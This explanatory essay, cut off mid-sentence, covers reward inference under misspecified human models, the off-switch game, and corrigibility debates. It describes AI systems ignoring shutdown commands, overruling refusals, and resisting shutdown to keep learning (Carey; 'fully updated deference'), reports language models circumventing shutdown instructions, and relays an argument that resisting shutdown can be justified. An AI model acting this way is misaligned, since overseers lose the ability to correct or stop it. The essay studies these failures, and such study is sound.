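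Skalse and Abate's measure, STARC, gives the machine's mistake the worst possible score, even though it loses her only a hundredth of a staple. STARC first removes any differences between two reward functions that don't affect how they rank behaviours. It then scales both to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if they rank all behaviours the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites.

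There are good reasons for a measure of the machine's error to ignore the size of gains and losses. If the machine overestimated how much every trade matters to her by a factor of a thousand, its numbers would be far from the true ones, but it would still choose correctly. All its choices would be wrong if every gain and loss were tiny and it reversed their signs, even though its numbers would be very close to the true ones. But a measure that ignores size can't distinguish a reversed preference worth a hundredth of a staple from one worth a thousand staples.

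In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which a real person is unlikely to have. They suggest excluding small reward functions. But their shorter paper shows that requiring all reward functions to have the same numerical size isn't enough, because the theorem still holds. For example, a person might receive 100 staples whatever she answers and another hundredth of a staple if she accepts, so her reward is large but her choice hardly changes it. A designer would have to assume that her choices make a real difference to her.

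### Patience and hidden payoffs

An error about patience can do more damage. Suppose a deal affects the staples person today and tomorrow but is worth nothing to her on either day, and the machine sees only that she is indifferent to it. If the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 99 staples today and a loss of 100 tomorrow would also fit what it sees, since 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. But if her real factor is 0.98, those payoffs would make the deal worth 99 − 98 = 1 staple. A gain of 9,900 followed by a loss of 10,000 would fit too, and would make the deal worth 100 staples.

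The error can therefore be as large as we like, however close the two discount factors are. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard choice models is robust to even the smallest error in the discount factor or in assumptions about how actions affect the world. These results are more worrying than the one about tiny rewards, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and published estimates of human discounting vary widely.

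Hong and colleagues' limit for short-sighted people is compatible with this because they assume that rewards have a maximum size and that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Capping payoffs at 5 staples, for example, would rule out a gain of 99 followed by a loss of 100. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and point out that several usually fit equally well in practice. They agree that restricting the reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is still allowed. A designer who knows little about what a person wants can't be sure that it is.

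### What survives a wrong model

Skalse and Abate asked in an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which errors do no harm once the machine has unlimited data. They used two standards. The weaker one requires the learned reward to have the same best behaviour as the true reward, and the stronger one also requires it to rank all other behaviours correctly.

A machine that assumes noisy rationality meets the weaker standard whenever the person has some chance of choosing each option and is most likely to choose the best ones, whatever form her errors otherwise take. The biased staples person satisfies this condition at 9.5 and 11.5 staples, where the machine decided correctly for her, but not at 10.5, where it decided wrongly.

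The only error the stronger standard allows is a wrong value of β. If the machine assumes people always choose perfectly, neither standard allows any error.

Skalse and Abate's guarantee that a wrong β is harmless covers only the situation in which the machine learned. When the staples machine assumed β = 0.25, it estimated her rate at 8.5 instead of 10. It had seen only offers at 10.5 staples, and although it exaggerated her loss on those trades, it correctly ranked refusing above accepting. The harm came from using the exaggerated loss to work out her response to a different offer. At 9.5 staples, the machine predicts that she would lose one staple's worth, when she would gain half of one.

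The exception for β also extends beyond the noisily rational formula. Skalse and Abate show that any continuous choice model has to respond to the overall size of the rewards. If it didn't, we could shrink all of a person's rewards towards zero without changing her behaviour, so she would behave exactly like someone who wants nothing. The same would be true of everyone, so all people would behave alike. Because behaviour depends on the size of the rewards, an error about the noise level can appear as an error about that size, which doesn't affect the ranking.

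### Learning in one place and acting in another

Machines usually also act in situations they did not learn from. Skalse and Abate prove that even with a perfectly accurate choice model, a reward learned in one environment can be as wrong as possible in another, however similar the two are. This is because, as in the discounting example, several reward functions explain the original behaviour equally well but lead to different behaviour once circumstances change.

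Later work suggests this problem is easier to solve than it first appeared. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that observing someone in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the right reward function. In their method, the machine chooses the environment for each demonstration, first trying each one in turn and then picking the one expected to be most informative. They prove that the loss from acting on the learned reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, even in the worst of the available environments. In their tests, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

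These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the machine already knows, that the machine knows how each environment works, and that the person is noisily rational with a known β. Villin and colleagues report that if the person doesn't fit that model, for example because β is wrong, all their transfer results still hold, but with an additional error proportional to how much worse the person does than the model expects. More demonstrations reduce the rest of the error, but not this part.

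Villin and colleagues measure error by what the person loses, which avoids some of the difficulties with the other measures. Over a hundred offers at 10.5, the biased staples person loses about 31 staples' worth, while an unbiased person with the same noise loses about 19, a difference of 0.12 staples per offer. If a machine learned θ = 11 and then chose as noisily as she does, it would also accept 62% of the offers, and she would lose the same extra 0.12. Villin and colleagues compare noisy choosers of this kind. A machine that always took what it thought was the better option would accept every offer, and she would lose 0.19 more per offer than with the noisy machine.

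### Tests with one unknown number

Hong and colleagues tested whether errors stay small for more natural biases than the one in their negative result. In their simplest problem, a simulated person crosses a small grid towards a goal worth 3 points. She can stop early at a waypoint worth 1 point, and if she steps into lava, she is stuck there with nothing. She moves in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The machine assumes that she is noisily rational and understands the grid, and it has to infer what the goal is worth to her.

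In some runs she underestimates how often she will slip, so she heads for the distant goal when the waypoint would be safer. In others she is short-sighted and chooses the waypoint too readily. In three versions of the grid, small divergences always went with small errors in the inferred value. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of her underlying mistake did, because the same false belief about slipping changed her behaviour more in some grids than in others.

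The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines would push the spacecraft sideways or hadn't finished learning the game.

Finally, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people and trained one program to imitate them all. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed they were skilled would infer the wrong location for the landing pad. They then gave the machine a series of models of the players, each mixing near-perfect play with the imitation program's play in different proportions. The more closely the model resembled the real players, the more accurately the machine located the pad.

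This is good evidence that a better model helps in problems like these, but the tests were favourable in two ways. The machine had to learn only one number in each test, within a known range, so the large offsetting payoffs in Skalse and Abate's theorem could not arise. The models also improved by moving straight towards the true behaviour. A researcher who corrects one bias and leaves another may not get such steady progress. For example, suppose politeness shifts the staples person one staple towards accepting, and reluctance to part with her staples shifts her one staple towards refusing. The biases cancel, so a machine that ignores both estimates her values correctly. Correcting only for politeness would make the estimate one staple too low.

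### Bias that helps and bias that misleads

A year earlier, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had compared many more biases in *Human irrationality* and found that these can be useful. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, which makes it hard to check what the machine has inferred. Each bias changed the standard calculation of how good an action is. Some simulated people were optimists, who overrate the chance of good outcomes, and some judged an experience by its best moment. Others were short-sighted, loss-averse or wrong about how much control they had.

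Chan and colleagues' first tests used 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten situations and two actions. The machine chose between 64 possible reward functions after watching 3, 15 or 30 actions. They scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. If all 64 start out equally likely, a machine that has learned nothing scores 4.16.

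When the machine knew exactly which bias the person had, it learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every type of bias except loss aversion. With 30 actions, it learned most from a strong optimist, then from people who badly misjudged their control over events, then from noisily rational people with β = 10. The second group's error was in an unexpected direction, since they treated an action's possible outcomes as almost equally likely.

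A bias makes values easier to learn when it makes people with different values behave differently. In one driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she cares about speed, because that is the best plan in both cases. A short-sighted driver makes worse choices, but they reveal whether she cares about speed, because she starts to overtake on the wrong side if she does and stays in her lane if she doesn't.

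However, the comparison uses the most informative setting for each bias, and many other settings made learning harder. It also gives the machine a perfect model of the bias. Chan and colleagues found that a machine that wrongly assumes biased people are noisily rational can do worse than one that ignores their behaviour and keeps its prior.

This also happens in the staples example. Before any offers, the machine gives the true rate a probability of one half, so its log loss is 0.69. After a hundred offers to the biased person, the odds against the true rate are 163,000 to 1 and the log loss is 12.

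Chan and colleagues also report that a machine that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one that used the noisily rational model. This supports Hong and colleagues' hope that imperfect improvements are worth making. If the staples machine assumed a bias of 0.7 staples instead of 1, it would estimate her rate at 10.3 and correctly refuse to buy at 10.5.

### Noise levels with little data

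Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β does no harm seems to conflict with *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, which warned against overestimating β. They differ partly because Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, whereas real machines often have to learn from a few answers.

Suppose the staples person is unbiased, with a true β of 1, and the machine compares θ = 10 with θ = 11 after five offers at 10.5 staples. The table shows the machine's average log loss.

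| Assumed β | Average log loss after five offers |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| No learning | 0.69 |

A machine that assumes β = 4 does worse than one that ignores her answers. By chance, she accepts at least three of the five offers about 28% of the time, and this machine treats that as strong evidence. If she accepts four and refuses one, it gives odds of about 400 to 1 for the wrong rate, while a machine with the correct β gives 4.5 to 1. A machine that assumes β = 0.25 learns slowly but rarely becomes sure of anything false. After a hundred offers, the average log loss with β = 4 has fallen to about 0.04, so the mistake does little harm with enough data.

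The 2022 paper proposes fitting β separately to each type of feedback. People may find it much easier to say which of two results they prefer than to demonstrate the right behaviour. A single β would then be too low for their comparisons or too high for their demonstrations, and setting it too high is more dangerous.

### Risky offers

So far the person has known what she would get. Suppose the machine now offers her a sealed box for 7.5 staples, with an 80% chance that it contains a paperclip. A paperclip is worth ten staples to her, so the box is worth eight on average and she should buy it. But she may care more about losing 7.5 staples than about gaining 2.5.

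Chan and colleagues represent loss aversion by replacing a gain of r with ln(1 + r) and a loss of r with −ln(1 + r) times some factor. With a factor of 2.5, the box is worth

0.8 × ln(3.5) − 0.2 × 2.5 × ln(8.5) ≈ 1.00 − 1.07 = −0.07

to her, so she accepts about 48% of the time if β = 1. A machine that assumes she is indifferent to risk looks for the rate at which 0.8 × θ − 7.5 = −0.07, and concludes that a paperclip is worth only 9.29 staples to her.

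If the machine offered her paperclips for certain, she would accept half the time at exactly ten staples, because the formula also assigns zero value to an offer that gains her nothing. A machine that learns her rate from boxes therefore gets a different answer from one that learns it from ordinary offers, and the difference would reveal the error.

Minae Kwon and colleagues tested a related model on real people in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020). Robots that used prospect theory predicted people's choices under risk better than robots that assumed noisy rationality, and they were safer and more efficient to work with. Better prediction doesn't settle whether a robot should respect a person's caution or correct it.

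### Teaching the machine

In an assistance game, a person may act to teach the machine. The machine can interpret her behaviour literally (as ordinary choices) or as teaching, and either interpretation can be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved that the literal interpretation is the safer mistake when the person and the machine have the same reward.

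The proof starts with a literal machine, which responds as well as possible to a person who isn't teaching. Replacing it with a machine that expects teaching therefore can't improve the result for that person. If the person instead starts teaching the literal machine, she chooses the actions that get the best result from it. She could still act as before, so the result can't get worse. A literal machine therefore does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, and with an ordinary person it does at least as well as a machine that wrongly expects teaching.

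The argument depends on the teacher knowing how the machine will interpret her actions. If she teaches with a different kind of learner in mind, her actions may mislead a machine that takes them literally. The argument also assumes that both sides play their roles perfectly, which a biased teacher doesn't do.

### Options the person never had

The machine can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Suppose the staples person is unbiased and the machine offers her paperclips for nine staples each, which is a good trade for her. A third of the offers never reach her, but the machine counts each missing reply as a refusal. She accepts 73% of the offers she sees, which is 49% of all offers. The machine therefore estimates that a paperclip is worth about 8.95 staples to her and stops offering the trade.

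Skalse and Abate cite *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, as showing that errors about the available options can be catastrophic. *I Know What You Meant* (2020), by Ananth Jonnavittula and Dylan Losey, studies people who physically can't show a robot what they want. A robot that overestimates what such people could have done can become fully confident in the wrong reward, because it mistakes the best they could do for what they wanted. Jonnavittula and Losey argue that robots should lean towards underestimating people's options.

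### Costly and harmless errors

The next table uses the staples example to compare several of these errors in the same unit. In each row, the true rate is ten staples, the true β is 1 and the machine has made a very large number of offers. The third column gives the most the person could lose, or fail to gain, on a single paperclip if the machine acts on its estimate.

| What the machine gets wrong | Estimate | Largest cost per paperclip | Offers that would reveal the error |
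|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores a bias of one staple | 11 | 1 | None of the same kind |
| It assumes β = 0.25 and offers only 10.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | Offers at several rates |
| It assumes β = 4 and offers only 10.5 | 10.375 | 0.375 | Offers at several rates |
| It offers 9 and doesn't know that she misses a third of its offers | 8.95 | 1.05 | Very cheap offers, a third of which she would still seem to refuse |
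| It offers only boxes and ignores loss aversion | 9.29 | 0.71 | Offers of a certain paperclip |

Assuming a β that is too low does the most harm, but this error is also among the easiest to find and correct. Overestimating β does little harm here because the machine has plenty of data, but it does much more when the machine has to decide after a few answers. The lasting bias is harder to correct than either error in β, because no offer of the same kind would reveal it.

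She loses at most 1.5 staples from any of these errors, because the machine has only one number to learn and each offer involves a single paperclip. The catastrophic cases in Skalse and Abate's theorems involve rewards with many parts, where a large mistake about one part can cancel a large mistake about another until circumstances change. Hong and colleagues' experiments are the most reassuring evidence, but they didn't test rewards of that kind.

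## When the machine stops heeding a refusal

A machine that has learned what a paperclip is worth to someone can either ask her before each trade or trade without asking. If it asks, she can refuse a bad trade, which limits the harm a false belief can do. But a machine whose only goal is the best result for her has a reason to ask only if it predicts that her answer will improve the result. A false belief about her values can lead it to predict that her answer will make the result worse.

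### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this decision to its simplest form. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot only has probabilities for it. The robot can do three things:

- It can act at once, which gives her U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her its plan and waiting. She then either allows the action and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.

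The robot picks whichever option is best for her on average. In the staples example, the action is a trade, U is v − p, and refusing an offer amounts to pressing the off switch.

If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is never worse than the other options. She allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so deferring gives the robot the average of max(U, 0). That is at least the average of U, which the robot gets by acting, and at least 0, which it gets by switching itself off.

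For example, suppose the machine is 99% sure that a paperclip is worth 11 staples to her and thinks there is a 1% chance it is worth 10. Buying one for 10.5 staples without asking gains her an average of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.49 staples. If she always chooses correctly, asking first raises the average to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, because she would block the trade when it would harm her. A machine that was completely certain would expect asking to make no difference.

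This works only because her answer depends on what she wants. Suppose the robot instead assumed that she says "off" a fixed share of the time, whatever U is. Deferring would then give a weighted average of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off in this way to being struck by lightning, which would stop the robot but give it no information about what she wants.

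### When the person makes mistakes

If the robot is certain of U and the person sometimes errs, deferring is no longer the best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Most cases lie between the toddler and the perfect chooser. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives how much better deferring is than the next best option:

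Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override).

The slope is how quickly the probability that she allows the action rises as U rises. An override is a decision she makes against the robot's best guess. The robot would expect to lose |μ| × P(override) if her overrides were random, and it expects to gain σ² × E[slope] because they aren't. As the robot learns more about her, σ² shrinks and so does this gain. If she still makes mistakes, the robot eventually estimates that it does better by not asking.

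Later versions of the game kept this trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot to have any distribution of beliefs, and finds that whether it defers essentially depends on its confidence that it will decide correctly and its confidence that the human will. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns a person's utility from a record of her choices, and she sometimes can't tell similar options apart. The paper proves that such a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on models that output only a single best guess, as standard neural networks do.

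Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, and varied how uncertain it remained afterwards. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer, but the robot was most useful to the customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

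### How soon the machine stops asking

In the staples example, the machine compares θ = 10 with θ = 11, assumes β = 1 and can buy a paperclip for 10.5 staples. It expects an unbiased person to accept 62% of the time if her rate is 11 and 38% of the time if it is 10. If q is its probability for θ = 11, then buying without asking is worth

0.5 × q − 0.5 × (1 − q) = q − 0.5,

and asking first is worth

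0.62 × 0.5 × q − 0.38 × 0.5 × (1 − q) ≈ 0.5q − 0.19.

| Her answers so far | Probability of θ = 11 | Buy without asking | Ask first | Don't buy | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more refusals than acceptances | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.05 | 0 | Don't buy |
| One more refusal | 0.38 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | Ask or don't buy |
| Equal numbers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | Ask |
| One more acceptance | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | Ask or buy |
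| Two more acceptances | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0 | Buy |
| Very many more acceptances | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 | Buy |

A machine that looks only one trade ahead stops asking once she has accepted two more offers than she has refused. It is then only 73% sure that her rate is 11. A refusal would bring that back to 62%, and it would still expect the trade to benefit her. Since it would expect this whichever answer she gave, asking only creates a risk that she will turn the trade down.

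If the machine keeps asking whenever it is indifferent, it reaches one of the two stopping points after fewer than four questions on average. With the biased person, who accepts 62% of these offers, it ends up buying without asking 73% of the time. The rest of the time it stops buying, which is the right decision. The same can happen with an unbiased person with a rate of 10, but the machine ends up buying without asking her only 27% of the time.

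A machine that looked further ahead would ask for longer. Suppose it has just reached two net acceptances and is considering asking about the next five offers before deciding what to do about the rest. It calculates that it would lose about 0.27 staples' worth by asking, because she may refuse some good trades. But the answers would improve each later trade by about 0.025 on average, so asking is worthwhile if more than about eleven trades will follow. Asking for longer makes an unlucky start less harmful when the person is unbiased, but it makes things worse with the biased person, because the extra answers mostly push the machine towards 11.

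Once the machine is certain that θ = 11, it expects to gain 0.5 staples' worth for her by buying and 0.31 by asking, so it calculates that her refusals leave her 0.19 worse off per offer. Her true rate is 10, so the real figures are −0.5 and −0.31, and her refusals leave her better off by the same amount.

### Orders that seem to make no sense

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is part of the set-up. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns from a person's orders and decides each time whether to follow them. In the simulations, the person orders one of ten actions in each round. Her reward for an action is a weighted sum of its ten features, and only she knows the weights. She is noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action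 that scores best under its estimate.

If its model is right, a robot that acts on the average of its posterior over a person's values does at least as well, on average, as one that obeys every order. It becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, but her mistakes also slow its learning.

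Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When some features were missing, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and the person could be worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. When the list contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the right list, and the person was still better off than with a robot that always obeyed.

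Missing features make a machine stop heeding refusals because they make good orders look like mistakes. Suppose an unbiased person values blue paperclips at 12 staples and grey ones at 8, and the machine can't see colour. It offers her equal numbers of each at 9 staples. She accepts 95% of the blue ones and 27% of the grey ones, or 61% overall. The machine becomes certain that every paperclip is worth about 9.45 staples to her, so it treats all her refusals as errors.

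| How the machine behaves | Average gain per offer |
|---|---|
| It follows her answers | 1.29 staples |
| It can't see colour and buys every paperclip | 1.00 staple |
| It sees colour and buys only blue paperclips | 1.50 staples |

Overruling her is an improvement only if the machine's model includes the features she bases her choices on. A machine whose model has too many features can explain almost any order she gives, so it is slower to dismiss one as a mistake.

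Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features from the robot's response to its first order. Their robot adopts the weights that make a person's orders most probable. Some set of weights nearly always makes a single order the best choice, so the robot should follow the first one. In a rare exception, a person can lose a paperclip and a staple, keep what she has, or gain one of each. No fixed values for paperclips and staples make keeping what she has strictly the best option. If she chooses it anyway, she may care about something else, such as a tidy desk.

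In the test, the robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, it is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the original one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The test wouldn't detect the bias in the staples example, because any answer to a single offer is consistent with some exchange rate. It can also fail completely if the robot misclassifies what it sees. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It watches a person repeatedly choose the good one, predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test. Then it takes over and performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the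 robot permanently ignores her shutdown commands.

### A command that carries the wrong information

Carey's main examples show how a programming error can make a robot ignore a shutdown command even though it is still uncertain about what the person wants. The person is equally likely to be one of two types, and only she knows which. The robot can take a safe path worth 1, or a risky path worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates that the risky path is still worth 2 to the first type but 54 to the second.

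The faulty robot takes the risky path whatever she orders, because it believes that both types would benefit. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and she is the second type, in which case she loses 50. Even if a correctly programmed robot always makes the right choice, the average result is −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky path. Switching off is worth 0, and the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the command. The robot learns the person's type from the command but is wrong about what that type wants.

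Carey tries several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, she can get 0.9 on average by ordering the safe path first and then shutting the robot down if it takes the risky one.
- If there is a way round the place where the command works, the faulty robot takes it, because a person who sometimes errs might press the switch.
- If shutting down earns the robot a reward of 100, the correctly programmed robot shuts down as well and does nothing useful.
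- If shutting down earns exactly what the robot expected from continuing, its behaviour depends on trivial details. It goes to the switch if avoiding it costs 0.01, and avoids the switch if doing so gains 0.01.

The earlier theorems don't rule this out, because they assume the robot draws the correct conclusions from the person's actions. Carey argues that a shutdown command should work even when other parts of the system contain serious errors, since that is when people most need it.

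These games show that the failure is possible but not how likely it is, because Carey chose the probabilities and payoffs. The result also depends on the robot having no doubt about its own reward formula. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the sign was wrong, it would stop when told to. Carey assumes that the person errs less than 1% of the time, so a shutdown command would make the robot more than 90% sure that continuing would leave her 50 worse off. Carey replies that no machine can reason about every possible mistake in its own design. Programmers will have to use approximations, and a mistake may lie in something the approximations leave out.

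### Repeated trades, costly questions and private information

In the original off-switch game, there is only one decision, and asking the person has no downside. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens without these assumptions. Suppose the machine can buy paperclips or sell them, and it has a hundred rounds. It proposes to buy, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would have nothing to lose by obeying, but here it could do nothing for a round and then propose to sell. So it heeds her refusal of the purchase but ignores her command to shut down. The essay's solution is to let her answer "wait" as well. If she tells the machine to shut down when she could have said "wait", it can conclude that none of its other proposals would be worth hearing.

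Questions also take up her time. In the staples example, asking is better than the next best option by at most 0.06 staples' worth, and by that much only when the machine considers the two rates equally likely. If the time she spends answering matters more to her than that, the machine will never ask. The essay suggests having her approve only small, simple steps that she can judge accurately, but this would mean many more questions. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. A commenter adds that small steps aren't always easy to judge, since nobody could tell whether a machine was safe by checking each bit it sends over the internet.

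The essay is fairly optimistic about what happens when a machine stops deferring. The disobedient machines in its examples typically wait or look for more information, and rarely carry out the action the person refused. The staples machine is less reassuring, because once it is confident that the person has made a mistake, it makes the trade she would have refused.

A machine may also have a good reason not to ask. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues' *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the person is perfectly rational, but she and the machine know different things. She wants to delete some files, and only she knows which of two versions of an operating system she has. The machine has written code that works on one of the versions, and only the machine knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely.

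| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, her best policy is to refuse when she has version 1.0 and agree when she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. This is better because the older code does little harm on the wrong system, and she can now infer from a question that the machine has the newer code, which could crash her computer.

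Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. Between that case and its opposite, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In one variation, the machine asks less often when she sees the full version number instead of just its first digit, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. So a machine that skips a question may be doing what is best for her. They add that the payoffs in such a game may not capture everything people want, in which case a machine that avoids shutdown to maximise them could still be worrying.

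These results are all theorems, simulations or small worked examples. There is also some evidence that real systems resist shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown instruction to finish their tasks. The experiment isn't direct evidence for the mechanism described here, because it doesn't show that the models took people's refusals as a sign that those people were mistaken.

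### The fully updated machine

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note another limitation of their game. The robot's only source of information about what the person wants is the pressing of the switch. If there were other sources, they write, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. This possibility underlies a long dispute about whether uncertainty can keep a powerful machine under human control.

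Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute with an example. A machine assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The machine rules out blue paperclips, leaving two possibilities. It could pick one and have a 50% chance of being right, or make half of each and get half the possible value for certain. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they actually want, so shutting down is best as long as they can achieve more than half of that value by themselves. With a million possibilities instead of two, they would have to achieve very little for shutting down to be best.

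MIRI, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects that the machine has a better option than accepting shutdown. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that it can avoid being shut down, learn as much as possible about what people want, and then pursue that itself. Once it has learned everything worth learning, it is fully updated and has no further reason to defer. If it expects to reach this point, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now, because shutdown would prevent it from learning and then acting.

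Arbital considers whether designers could prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't find out which possibility is right. But the machine defers only if it thinks people's behaviour reflects what they want, and in that case it can learn what they want by watching them. If it thinks their behaviour is unrelated to what they want, it has no reason to defer. It then averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts as if that average were its fixed goal.

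Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky both responded to the Astral Codex Ten post. Russell argued that a machine could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. He added that a small error might not matter much. If the machine's prior excludes people's true values but includes values 0.1% different from those, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would get on their own.

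Yudkowsky replied that the machine can stop exploring without being certain. It does so when more information is no longer worth gathering, and then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs. He is more concerned that, for any learning rule people currently know how to write down, this average will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. If someone did find a rule that led to the right values, the machine would be safe to leave in charge, but it still wouldn't let anyone switch it off. The post's author concludes that the disagreement is about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

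Rohin Shah, who summarized Russell's book, doesn't think that resisting shutdown is always a fault. Good parents don't comply when a toddler in a tantrum wishes them dead. A machine with a correct choice model and a prior that covers the true values would learn for a long time before acting on a large scale, and it would then be right to overrule some commands. Shah accepts that nobody knows how to specify the model and the prior correctly, and that the margin for error may be narrow. But he doubts that a slightly wrong choice model would lead a machine to conclude that people don't mind being murdered, because there is so much evidence that they do.

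### An uncertain machine that doesn't ask

One machine in the staples example is fully updated but still uncertain. It allows for a bias of unknown size, and her choices reveal only that v + b = 11. Its estimate of v stays at 10.7 staples, with a standard deviation of 0.95, however many of these offers it makes. It can then buy a paperclip for 10.5 staples.

Buying without asking is worth 10.7 − 10.5 = 0.2 on average. If the machine asks, it predicts a 62% chance that she will accept. Because it has already determined v + b, this prediction is the same whether v is 10 or 11, so it learns nothing new about v from her answer. Asking is therefore worth 0.62 × 0.2 ≈ 0.12, and the machine buys without asking.

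The machine is unsure enough of v that it could have kept asking. If it were equally unsure of v but believed she was unbiased, it would expect her answers to reflect v, and asking would be worth about 0.30. Whether the machine defers therefore depends on whether it expects to learn something from her refusal, and uncertainty alone doesn't ensure that.

Yudkowsky is right about this machine. It assigns a 42% probability to the trade being bad for her and makes the trade anyway. Russell's point about priors doesn't protect her, because the machine never excluded the truth. It assigns a probability of about 23% to her rate being 10 or less.

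Russell's point about small errors is stronger. Suppose that prices are spread evenly between 5 and 15 staples. If the biased person answers every offer herself, she loses about 0.20 staples' worth per offer compared with perfect choices, because of her bias and random slips. The machine makes mistakes only between 10 and 10.7, and she loses about 0.02 per offer from them. Even with the original machine, which is certain that her rate is 11, she would lose only 0.05. She is better off letting either machine trade for her, unless most of the offers fall in the narrow range where it is wrong.

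Shah's claim that overruling can be right also holds. If her rate really were 11 and she had no bias, buying at 10.5 without asking would gain her 0.19 more per offer than asking. But the machine can't tell that unbiased person from the biased one, so its decision depends on its prior for the bias. If its designer had assumed an average lean of more than about 0.22 staples towards accepting, instead of none, the machine's estimate would have fallen below 10.5 and it would have declined the trade, also without asking her. A small change in the assumed bias can therefore reverse the decision on close calls, but not on obvious ones, since no reasonable assumption about her bias would lead the machine to pay 15 staples for a paperclip.

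Other kinds of evidence could still distinguish v from b. Shah expects a realistic assistant to use what people say as well as what they do. But the assistant would have to model how their statements relate to their values, and that model could be wrong too.

The example also favours Russell because it involves only one number. His 99.9% figure assumes that the machine's values are close to hers in every situation it might bring about. Skalse and Abate's results show that a good fit to her past choices doesn't guarantee this when a reward has many parts.

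## The same inference in language models trained on human comparisons

Companies that build chat assistants also infer values from choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems that use RLHF or a variant of it.

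### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual model of the raters is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

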